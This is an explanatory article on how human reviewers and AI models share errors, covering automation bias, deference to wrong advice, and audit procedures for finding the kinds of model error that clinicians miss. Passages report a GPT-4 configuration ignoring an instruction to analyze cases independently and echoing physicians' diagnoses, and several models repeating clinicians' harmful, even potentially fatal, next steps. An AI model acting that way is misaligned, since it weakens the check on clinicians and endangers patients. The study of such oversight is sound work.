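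A biopsy can usually show whether a woman has cancer, but experts may still disagree about what the image shows. Fourteen radiologists re-read the images of the 26 cancers in van Winkel and colleagues' study, and their agreement on features such as visibility and shape was only poor to fair. If a similar panel had supplied the reference answers, the choice of radiologists could have changed which readings counted as errors.

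For written cases, experts usually supply the reference answers. In 34% of the Human Dx cases, the author listed more than one correct diagnosis, and any of them was accepted. Under a stricter key, some of the accepted answers would have counted as errors, and as shared errors when both a physician and a model had named an alternative.

The problem is more serious when the experts under study also set the reference answers, as in literature screening, where researchers read titles and abstracts to decide which papers belong in a review. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compared researchers' decisions with language models' on more than 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews. Their agreement on which papers to include, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.52 to 0.77. This is not a measure of error consistency.

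The study treats the researchers' final decision as correct, so it cannot count papers on which both the researchers and the models were wrong. The research team attributed five of the 108 disagreements in the published table to human error. Others came from unclear boundaries. One model excluded a study of Volvo Trucks because it didn't classify the company as part of the software industry. The researcher counted any company that develops software, though someone else might reasonably have agreed with the model.

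Checking only the items on which a person and a model disagree makes the overlap in their mistakes look smaller than it is. Suppose a researcher wrongly excludes 30 of 1,000 papers and a model wrongly excludes 20 of those 30. A review of the disagreements can find the ten that the model included. The other 20 stay in the reference answers as correct exclusions unless someone also checks the papers they agreed on.

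The results also depend on how researchers combine the models' decisions. In one of the six reviews, the team counted a paper as included only if all three models chose it, which gave 43 papers and a kappa of 0.77. Counting a paper if either of two models chose it would have given 228 papers and a kappa of 0.13, mainly because Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any mention of industry relevance as evidence that a study had taken place in the software industry.

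Mistakes shared by an expert and a model can also be hard to detect in peer review and legal judgments, where an editor's or judge's decision may be the only available reference answer. In programming, a test can sometimes reveal a bug that both the reviewer and the model missed, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that whoever writes the test may make the same mistake.

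## Why errors made alone differ from errors missed in review

Most of the results so far describe people who answered without seeing the model's output, whereas someone who checks a model's work sees it. A physician who would have reached the right diagnosis alone may accept a convincing wrong one from the model. Another physician, who could not have found the right diagnosis alone, may still notice that the model's answer contradicts a test result.

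The unaided rate is the conditional miss rate when a person answers alone. Its counterpart, the review rate, is the share of the model's errors that the same person fails to reject when shown them. The value of a human check depends on the review rate, but error consistency describes only unaided answers.

### From one miss rate to the other

Suppose the model is wrong on an item, and let u be the probability that the person would also have been wrong alone. Let d be the probability that a person who would have been right accepts the model's answer anyway (deference). Let r be the probability that a person who would have been wrong rejects it anyway (recognition). Then

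review miss rate = (1 − u)·d + u·(1 − r)

In the running example, the model makes 100 errors, and the person working alone shares either 20 or 80 of them:

| Effect of seeing the model's answer | Review miss rate, 20 shared errors | Review miss rate, 80 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0, r = 0) | 20% | 80% |
| Deference only (d = 50%, r = 0) | 60% | 90% |
| Recognition only (d = 0, r = 50%) | 10% | 40% |
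| Both (d = 50%, r = 50%) | 50% | 50% |

The difference between the two pairs in review is their difference in u multiplied by (1 − d − r). If d and r add up to 1, as in the last row, the overlap in unaided errors gives no information about review. The formula assumes that d and r are the same for both pairs, but they may differ.

A person who would have given a different wrong answer may reject the model's answer simply because the two disagree. In the version of the example where 60 of the 80 shared errors match, people could reject the other 20 this way, which would raise r to 25%. A reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, so a study of review should also report how often people reject correct answers.

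### Deference, anchoring and recognition

Deferring to a model is often reasonable. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, 83% of the time it is the model. A reviewer with no other information should therefore defer whenever the two disagree, but a reviewer who always defers catches none of the model's errors.

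In anchoring, the reviewer starts from the model's answer and adjusts it too little, perhaps by looking mainly for evidence that supports it. Researchers call the general tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary information "automation bias."

A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

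Planting errors lets researchers choose which cases get bad advice. A program's own mistakes tend to fall on harder cases, where people would do worse even without seeing its output. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision-support program suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Unless the researchers controlled for difficulty, we can't attribute that whole gap to clinicians deferring to the program. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a model makes by itself.

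Review may lower misses because recognizing a mistake is sometimes easier than avoiding it. Someone who can't solve an equation can still substitute a proposed solution and see that it fails. A doctor who doesn't know what is causing a rash may know that the patient is allergic to the drug the model recommends. Reviewers can catch a wrong answer this way only if it conflicts with something they know or can check, so they could miss a wrong but plausible diagnosis that fits all the recorded symptoms.

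### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested deference to AI advice in a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other half received error-free recommendations.

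| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

These differences are averages over all six cases, so the effect on the three cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. The physicians who received flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of those three cases, if both groups did equally well on the other three. Some of these physicians may not have read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model.

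The trial is strong evidence that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than correct advice. It doesn't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice, because both groups had access to the model. If the physicians would have been right 75% of the time alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 13 points and correct advice would have raised it by about 15. If they would have been right only 62% of the time, wrong advice did no harm and the entire difference came from correct advice helping. The usual summary, that wrong advice "cost" physicians 14 to 18 points, is easy to misread as a comparison with unaided work.

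### Errors in drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary kind of review. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the drafts as if to send them. Four drafts contained errors, either objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions.

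epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address the errors in the drafts sufficiently, and that 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. If both ranges refer to individual drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each one unchanged, and at least four others edited it without fixing the error. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the draft. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

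Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite what appears to be the same study as finding that physicians caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. Language models were worse at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of using a model to check clinical notes, and measured how often it gave a flawed note a lower score than the correct version. The rate was 79% to 94% when the flaw was added or altered content, but 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Chance would give 50%.

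Fox and colleagues infer that the weakness on omissions is specific to machine checkers, not common to all review. Four planted errors are too few to establish that, because one unusually obvious omission could hide a real difference. The physicians' detection rates were also equal but low, with around two thirds missing each error.

All 18 messages came with drafts, so we don't know how often the physicians would have made the same errors when writing their own replies. For free text, that rate could be close to zero while the rate of missing the errors in review is around 70%. A doctor writing from scratch is unlikely to invent the particular false statement that a model inserted, but may easily overlook it in a draft.

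### When the model sees the person's answer

The person can also influence the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians a customized GPT-4 for diagnosing written cases. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's answers.

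The researchers saw signs in the transcripts that the model was not following this instruction. They matched 29 cases from each group by case description and checked whether the model's list included all three diagnoses a physician had initially given. According to the 2025 preprint of the trial, both comparisons used physicians' answers from the group that answered first, so the model had seen those answers in one comparison but not in the other.

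| | Model answered first | Model answered second |
|---|---|---|
| Model listed all three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Model listed all of the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

Each group had 29 cases, so the first row corresponds to one case in the first group and 14 in the second. The rates are uncertain, with ranges of roughly 0% to 18% and 29% to 67%, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers planned this analysis only after the trial, and it doesn't show whether the repeated diagnoses were wrong.

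Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's reasoning affects models' answers, using 61 published case records and 21 configurations of eight models. When the clinician's reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Models also repeated harmful next steps suggested by the clinician. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 59% of those rated mildly harmful and 26% of those rated potentially fatal. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored the lost diagnostic accuracy in the three models the researchers tried this on.

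A model that has read the physician's answer is a weaker check on the physician, and its output can't be used to measure how often the two make the same mistakes when working alone. The physician and the model both have to answer before either sees the other's answer. Software can enforce this by withholding the physician's answer from the model, which is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it.

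Answering before seeing the model's analysis did not improve physicians' final results in the trial. Physicians who answered first scored 82% overall, compared with 85% for those who saw the analysis first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. But the model alone averaged 87%, so following it was a good strategy on these cases, and the higher scores don't show that physicians were better at catching its errors. Amoei and colleagues still recommend that clinicians record their own judgment first, to keep it independent of the model's.

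### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

How much people defer also depends on what they see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Online workers and an AI fact-checker judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times per sentence, and each time it searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. They took the most common verdict as its answer, and the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

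The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for their majority vote. The workers did better only on sentences where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

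This is a larger gain than the earlier studies of online workers found, although the researchers chose the 62% threshold because its results on the same sentences were among the best. The method also leaves the AI's more confident errors unreviewed. The figures imply that there were about 125 of these, out of about 236 errors in total, and that only the other 111 or so were among the 280 sentences sent to people.

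Jain and colleagues then tested ten forms of AI help for the workers, varying whether they saw search results, selected evidence, the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. Workers relied on the AI too much when they saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this kind of help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

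A likely reason is that evidence gives people something to judge without giving them a conclusion to copy. In the formula, it may increase recognition without increasing deference. But as the workers gained experience, evidence alone stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them toward a verdict became harmful. A miss rate measured in the first week of a new review process may therefore be wrong a few months later.

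The low-confidence sentences were also an unusual setting for review, because the AI was wrong on nearly 40% of them. People checking a model that is rarely wrong have more reason to trust it and may defer to it more.

### Testing the link

None of the results above gives miss rates both alone and in review for the same people on the same items. The safety-task study by Shi and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet's suggestions raised the miss rate on the model's errors from 63% to 79%, measured both rates on the same items but didn't track individual raters across conditions. Its totals are therefore consistent with different amounts of switching. If the suggestions corrected nobody who would have been wrong alone, 44% of those who would have been right alone switched to a wrong answer. If the suggestions corrected 20% of those who would have been wrong, 78% of those who would have been right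 switched.

Trials in which physicians answer, see the model's answer and then answer again come closer to measuring errors missed in review. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the model, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83, but the researchers don't separate the cases in which the model was wrong. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, had 50 physicians reconsider their answers after reading GPT-4's advice, but they used a single chest-pain scenario, so the study can't measure overlap across items.

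*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that physicians rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's suggestions, but they had few opportunities to do so. GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in its top three 77.1% of the time, and unassisted physicians did so 37.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, physicians would be right and the model wrong in only about 8.5% of cases, and in fewer if they tended to fail on the same ones. Even physicians who always adopted the model's answer would rarely have changed a right answer to a wrong one. The informative figure is how often physicians adopted the model's answer when they were right and the model was wrong.

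People who share few of a model's errors when working alone may therefore not catch most of its errors in review. To test whether they do, a researcher could fix the model's answers in advance and have each participant handle every item twice, several weeks apart, once answering alone and once seeing the model's answer and accepting or rejecting it. Half of the items should start with the unaided answer and half with the review, in random order. The items should include the model's own errors, not just planted ones, and enough correct answers to make the review realistic.

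The experiment also needs a control group that answers alone both times, because people change their answers even without advice. In the earlier example with 800 easy and 200 hard items, the person's first attempt is right on 60 of the 100 items the model gets wrong. On a second attempt with no memory of the first, the same person would on average get 18 of those 60 wrong and 18 of the other 40 right. Without a control group, a researcher could mistake these random changes for 30% deference and 45% recognition.

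The estimates would also be imprecise. If a participant is right on 80 of the model's 100 errors and wrong on 20, the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points for deference and 22 for recognition. A model that is right 96% of the time makes only four errors per 100 items, so the study would need many participants, and the analysis would have to account for variation among both people and items.

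If people can't realistically both answer and review the same item, each participant could answer half of the items alone and review the model's answers to the other half, while other participants do the reverse. This would show whether the model errors that people most often make alone are also the ones they most often miss in review, but not what any one person would have done on an item in the other condition.

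## How to find the error types human review is least likely to catch

A checker can have a high overall detection rate and still miss every error of one kind. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gives an extreme example from automated checking. The researchers planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grading program caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A rule-based checker caught only 71% of the faults overall, but each of those 38 records was caught by that checker, a group of language models, or both.

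Human reviewers may have gaps similar to the model's. Finding these gaps requires human and model answers to the same items, with the model's errors sorted by type.

### The procedure

1. Have the people who would do the reviewing answer the items without seeing the model's output. Run one fixed version of the model on the same items, with the same information.
2. Have experts score both sets of answers against reference answers chosen in advance, without knowing who gave which answer.
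3. Have someone who hasn't seen the people's results assign each model error to a type.
4. For each type, calculate the conditional miss rate, its ratio to people's error rate on all items, and the expected harm, which is frequency × miss rate × severity.
5. Repeat the measurement on new items for the types that look worst.
6. Plant errors of those types in real review work and count how many get through.

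The first two steps follow the "paired-error audit" that Amoei and colleagues propose for hospitals. Their audit would divide the results by type of case, while steps 3 to 5 divide them by type of model error. Amoei and colleagues also recommend repeating the audit with clinicians who can see the model's answers, which serves much the same purpose as step 6.

Researchers have to sort the errors into types before anyone looks at the human results. Otherwise, they could define a type to fit the errors that people happened to miss, and its miss rate would be high because of how they defined it.

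Collecting the human answers also takes care. Shi and colleagues found that their unassisted group included answers collected before they built their rating platform. On one task, this gave the unassisted group about seven answers per question, while the assisted groups had about three. A vote of seven is more accurate than a vote of three, so the imbalance reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another task, their software discarded 26% of the unassisted answers over formatting such as "1. TRUE," but almost none from one of the assisted groups. They corrected both problems. A hospital where one clinician will check each case should use individual answers in its audit, not a vote.

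### A hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases

Amoei and colleagues illustrate their audit with invented numbers. In 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 80, only the model on 60, and both on 15. The clinician's error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about seven. The 15 shared errors are 2.1 times the number expected under independence.

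Error consistency is still low. The observed agreement is 0.860 and the chance agreement is 0.844, so κ is 0.016 / 0.156, or about 0.10. There are twice as many shared errors as independence would give, but a reader who saw only κ might think the errors were nearly independent. κ is low because the clinician is right on 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong. If the clinician had been wrong on all 75, κ would have been 0.87.

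Amoei and colleagues recommend setting a limit on shared errors before the audit. Their example is 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors, which is about 8.6 cases here. The 95% interval for the shared error rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, so the pair narrowly fails. If the interval had included the limit, the hospital would have needed to score more cases or restrict the model's use. Amoei and colleagues also want a stricter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm.

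Passing this test is difficult even for a pair whose errors are independent. At the example's error rates, Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair passes in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. With 1,000 cases, the whole interval is below the limit only if the pair shares at most two errors, but chance alone would produce about seven shared errors. Raising the pass rate to 90% would require roughly 40,000 cases.

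The 1.2 limit may also be too strict, since items that are hard for both people and models can be enough to push the overlap above it. In the studies described earlier, physicians and models missed the same diagnoses 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as expected, and online workers and GPT-5-mini shared errors 1.4 times as often. All these pairs would exceed the limit, yet combining physicians with models clearly improved diagnoses. A high ratio is more useful as a warning against multiplying the two error rates than as a reason to reject a model.

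Amoei and colleagues would send a case to a second clinician when the first clinician and the model disagree. In the example, they disagree on at least 140 of the 1,000 cases, so this would add considerable work. The second clinician also wouldn't see any of the 15 shared errors on which the first clinician and the model give the same wrong answer.

Amoei and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual, and no hospital has yet shown that the audit reduces harm. They suggest comparing the audit with checking a fixed share of cases and with review triggered by accuracy alone.

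### Splitting the model's errors by type

The totals don't show which of the model's errors the clinician tends to share. Suppose the 75 errors fall into the three types below. The types and their counts are invented for illustration and do not come from Amoei and colleagues.

| Type of model error | Model's errors | Clinician also wrong | Conditional miss rate, unaided (95% interval) | Ratio to the clinician's overall 9.5% |
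|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a finding that isn't in the record | 40 | 2 | 5% (1% to 17%) | 0.5 |
| Overlooks a drug interaction | 25 | 5 | 20% (9% to 39%) | 2.1 |
| Applies an outdated dosage rule | 10 | 8 | 80% (49% to 94%) | 8.4 |

The outdated rule causes 10 of the model's 75 errors, including 8 of the 15 that the clinician also makes. The clinician is wrong on 7 of the other 65, and chance alone would produce about 6, so nearly all of the excess overlap comes from this one type of error.

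Multiplying frequency by miss rate gives 2, 5 and 8 missed errors per 1,000 cases for the three types. Weighting by severity can change the order. If a missed drug interaction does twice as much harm on average as a missed wrong dose, interactions score 10 and doses 8.

Severity grades need written rules. Fox and colleagues had language models grade how serious it was for a clinical note to omit particular facts. Without a rubric, two models barely agreed beyond chance (Cohen's kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, but the models and facts were also different. Two clinicians who used the rubric on separate material matched its grades exactly on 25 of 32 findings and were never more than one grade away.

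These are unaided miss rates, so they are only a first guide to which errors people will miss in review.

A hospital also can't recognize an error type until someone checks the model's answer. To use the result, the hospital has to connect the type to something it can see before that check, such as a prescription for a drug affected by the old rule. It could then stop using the model for those prescriptions or add an automatic dose check.

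### Small numbers and many types

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which work better for small counts than the usual formula. Even so, ten errors are too few to tell whether the clinician would miss half of all outdated doses or nearly all of them.

Pooling information across types can make such estimates more stable by pulling each type's rate toward the overall 20%. A simple version adds five imaginary errors to each type and counts one of them as missed. The three rates become 3/45 = 7%, 6/30 = 20% and 9/15 = 60%. A type with only two errors, both missed, would fall from 100% to 43%, so two errors would no longer be enough to put it at the top of the list. In a full analysis, a hierarchical model uses how much the types differ to estimate how strongly to pull their rates toward the overall rate. Pooling usually improves the ranking, but it can understate the rate for a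 type that is exceptional.

When a researcher tests many error types and reports only the one with the highest miss rate, that rate will often be high by chance. Suppose the 75 errors fall into 15 types of five errors each, and the clinician's true miss rate is 20% for every type. There is still a 59% chance that at least one type will have an observed miss rate of 60% or more.

Chance is unlikely to explain how many dosage errors the clinician missed. If the true miss rate were 20%, the clinician would miss eight or more out of ten in only about one of every 13,000 audits. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies this probability by the number of error types tested, raises it to only about 1 in 4,300. This is valid only if the error type was defined before anyone saw the clinician's answers.

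The hospital should still repeat the measurement, because the worst type in one sample tends to look less extreme in the next. Collecting another 40 dosage errors would take about 4,000 ordinary cases. Selecting cases where the outdated rule applies would be quicker. If the miss rate were again 80%, the interval would narrow to 65% to 90%. The hospital must still use ordinary cases to estimate how often the error occurs, because the selected cases would exaggerate its frequency. Several clinicians should take part, because one person's misunderstanding of the rule could produce the whole result.

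### Difficulty or a shared misconception

The cases may be hard ones that most clinicians get wrong for various reasons, so a miss rate of 80% doesn't show that the clinician believes in the outdated rule.

To check whether difficulty explains the clinician's errors, the researcher can compare the cases the model got wrong with equally hard cases it got right. Suppose the clinician is wrong on eight of 40 other dosage cases of similar difficulty. The clinician then fails on 20% of the cases the model got right and 80% of those it got wrong. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. If the clinician had also been wrong on 32 of the 40 comparison cases, difficulty alone could explain the result.

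The researcher can't use the same clinician's answers to decide which cases are equally hard, because that would make the two error rates similar by construction. Instead, a separate group of clinicians could answer the cases, or experts could rate their difficulty without seeing anyone's answers. With either method, the cases the model got wrong may still be harder in some way it doesn't measure.

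The wrong answers provide further evidence. If the clinician prescribes the same outdated dose as the model in seven of the eight shared errors, both probably rely on the rule. General difficulty is more likely if the clinician gives various other wrong doses.

### Sorting errors automatically

Reading and sorting thousands of errors by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate it. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) started without a fixed list of categories. The researchers divided descriptions of errors by AI research agents into 58 batches and derived ten error types from each batch. They merged these in stages into a list of 12 to 18 types, so that a few common errors wouldn't dominate the list. They then assigned each error one main type. The counts therefore add up to the total number of errors, but when an error has two faults, the second isn't counted.

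*GRACE* (2026) used a language model to describe more than 30,000 faulty reasoning steps and then grouped the descriptions by meaning. This produced 138 groups and left 14% of the steps unassigned. The largest group contained about 10,700 logical errors, and the researchers had to split it in a second pass. Six of the 20 largest groups contained the same kind of mistake, confusing one person, thing or property with another, in different subject areas. The researchers merged these under "Confusion."

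*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) classifies errors by the missing skill, rather than by subject, from the start. Its prompt instructs a language model to use labels such as "Factual Error" rather than "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge."

Grouping errors only by kind makes sense for improving a model, but it could hide which errors human reviewers miss. A doctor may spot nearly every false statement about anatomy and miss most of those about a rare drug. A single category for factual errors would average the two miss rates. It is safer to label each error by kind of mistake and by subject, and to calculate miss rates for each kind and each subject.

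*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) similarly distinguishes the categories that researchers choose from the underlying causes of failure, which nobody can observe directly. Different categories can lead to different conclusions. If the sorter in the example had grouped drug interactions and outdated doses as "medication errors," the clinician would have missed 13 of 35, or 37%, and that figure would have hidden the 80% miss rate for outdated doses. Very narrow categories each contain too few errors to measure a miss rate reliably.

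Software that sorts the errors should have access to the reference answer but not the human answers. Without the reference answer, a language model may fail to recognize a mistake it would make itself. A person can then check a random sample of the software's labels.

### Predicting which errors people will miss

If software could predict which items people will get wrong, reviewers could give extra attention to the model's answers they were most likely to misjudge. Attempts to predict this have had limited success so far.

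Shi and colleagues tried a related task, predicting when a person would do better than the model. They trained a predictor on 794 questions that both people and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had answered. The predictor used the model's internal state after the model had processed the question but before it answered. Using the predictor to choose between people and the model was more accurate than either alone on two of eight tasks. On four others, the accuracy was exactly the same as people's, so the predictor may have sent every question in those tasks to people.

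The written rules that Shi and colleagues took from the earlier study brought no average gain over AI alone, but their effect varied by task. One rule assigned people simple factual questions that can be looked up. On a fact-finding task, the language model that applied the rules sent 98% of the questions to people, and accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower than with AI alone, though this could be due to chance. Accuracy also fell by 6.9 points on cultural questions but rose by 4.6 points on judging whether an AI was being deceptive.

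A pattern can also reflect how a test was built. Each cultural question listed several possible answers, and people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to mark each one true or false. In the cases where only one side was right, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times when Sonnet had marked more than one answer true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right 133 times and people 20 times. Anyone can use this pattern without knowing the correct answer, but it may depend on the design of this test, where 1,141 of the 1,227 questions had exactly one true answer and marking several was therefore nearly always a mistake.

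Predictions may also fail where safety matters most. Shi and colleagues compared assigning questions by content with assigning them by how consistently the model repeated its answer. Both methods overlooked about 59% of the items that only people got right on the robot-safety and deception tasks, but only 3% to 4% on the other five tasks. A hospital or company that uses predictions to choose what to review should therefore also review a random sample of the rest.

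### Unnamed error types and missing reference answers

The procedure can only measure error types that someone has already identified, so errors that fit no category deserve a closer look. These include errors that automatic grouping leaves unassigned and those that *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* would label "Hard to Analyze." A reviewer could start with the unclassified errors that the person also made. Any new type found this way is a hypothesis until it is tested on other items.

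Some types won't appear in the sample. A type that occurs once in 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of being absent from an audit of 1,000 cases. A rule by Alan Turing and I. J. Good roughly estimates the share of future errors that will belong to unseen types by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of errors found. If six of the 75 errors were the only ones of their type, about 8% of future errors would be of types that the audit didn't find.

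Some work has no reference answers, such as translating a text that nobody has translated before. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by their estimated risk of error. A panel of language models then judged 3,000 of them. Major errors made up 28.0% of the 500 translations ranked as riskiest, compared with an estimated 2.9% of the whole collection. Reviewing the riskiest 20% would catch about 40% of the major errors, and reviewing the riskiest 40% would catch about 63%.

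Reviewing the 20% of passages ranked riskiest finds twice as many major errors as reviewing a random 20%, but more than a third of the major errors are in the 60% ranked safest. The real figure could be higher, because the panel may make some of the same mistakes as the machine translator. To measure how often people make the same mistakes, specialists would need to translate a random sample of passages without seeing the machine's version, and a separate group would need to agree on acceptable translations.

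### Planting errors in real review

An audit of unaided answers can suggest which types of error to plant, but the planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of different severity in scientific papers and found that almost every automated reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The three best systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. A test of human reviewers that used only blatant errors could likewise overstate how well they catch the model's real errors. Copying errors the model has made avoids guessing how subtle the planted ones should be.

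Omissions are especially hard to plant. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and only 71 of the edited notes passed their checks. In most of the failures, the fact was still present somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. Someone therefore has to confirm that each fact is gone, or reviewers will be marked wrong for accepting a note that still contains it.

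Human detection rates for omissions vary widely. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians with access to the source document caught 50.4% of omissions, and another in which individual radiologists caught 42% to 92% of missing words. Fox and colleagues found no published detection rate for facts that are missing from their usual place in a note but still mentioned elsewhere.

Good results on planted errors may not carry over to real ones. In their constructed test, Fox and colleagues' automated method for finding omissions wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct notes. It flagged 22.4% of real notes in which earlier checks had found no error. Some of those flags may have been right, because real notes leave out more facts and the earlier checks could have missed some of these omissions. Human reviewers may also behave differently when an otherwise perfect document contains a single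 planted mistake.

The analysis has to allow for many reviewers seeing the same error. If ten people each see the same 20 planted errors, one unusually obvious error affects ten of the 200 decisions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested automated reviewers and grouped all decisions about the same planted error, which gave 145 groups. A study of people should group decisions by reviewer as well as by error.

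Reviewers should see the model's answers as they would in everyday work, because Jain and colleagues found that the form of AI help changes how much people rely on it. Planted errors should also be rare enough that reviewers don't start expecting them. In a hospital, the software must remove each planted error before it can affect patient care.

### Auditing again after an update

A model can become a worse complement to clinicians even as its average accuracy improves, which Amoei and colleagues call "complementarity drift." This can happen when a growing share of its remaining errors are on cases that clinicians also get wrong. It can also happen without any update to the model, as clinicians get used to it and question it less.

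Some measures can make a better model look worse. Suppose the model in the 1,000-case example receives one of two updates, and the clinician still makes 95 errors:

| | Original model | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 75 | 39 | 60 |
| Shared errors | 15 | 13 | 20 |
| Share of the model's errors that the clinician also gets wrong | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| Shared errors relative to the number expected if independent | 2.1 times | 3.5 times | 3.5 times |

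Update A removes 36 of the errors in which the model reports a nonexistent finding, including the two on which the clinician was also wrong. It is better than the original in every way that affects patients, but its conditional miss rate is higher because the clinician didn't share most of the errors it removes. Update B is also more accurate than the original, but it adds five shared errors. The last two rows are the same for both updates, so a hospital should also track the number of shared errors per 1,000 cases. Amoei and colleagues would treat a rise in this rate, or a fall in the number of clinician errors the model catches, as a sign of drift.

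When the model is updated, the hospital can run the new version on the old cases and compare its answers with those the clinicians already gave. Experts need to score only the model's answers that differ from the previous version's. This works as long as clinical practice hasn't changed and the developer hasn't trained the new version on those cases. Adding some recent cases to each audit helps with both problems.

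Even a paired comparison can be inconclusive. If update B adds 12 shared errors and removes 7, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 36% of the time. The hospital can examine each of the 12 new errors and, if most are of the same type, test that type on more cases.

Old cases can't show whether clinicians have become less critical of the model, so the hospital also needs to repeat the test with planted errors periodically. Amoei and colleagues would require a new audit after any significant version change or any safety warning, and would give named people the authority to pause the tool. They expect this to be hardest where vendors update their models often. They therefore advise hospitals, before buying a model, to secure access to logs and the right to test the model without showing its answers to clinicians.
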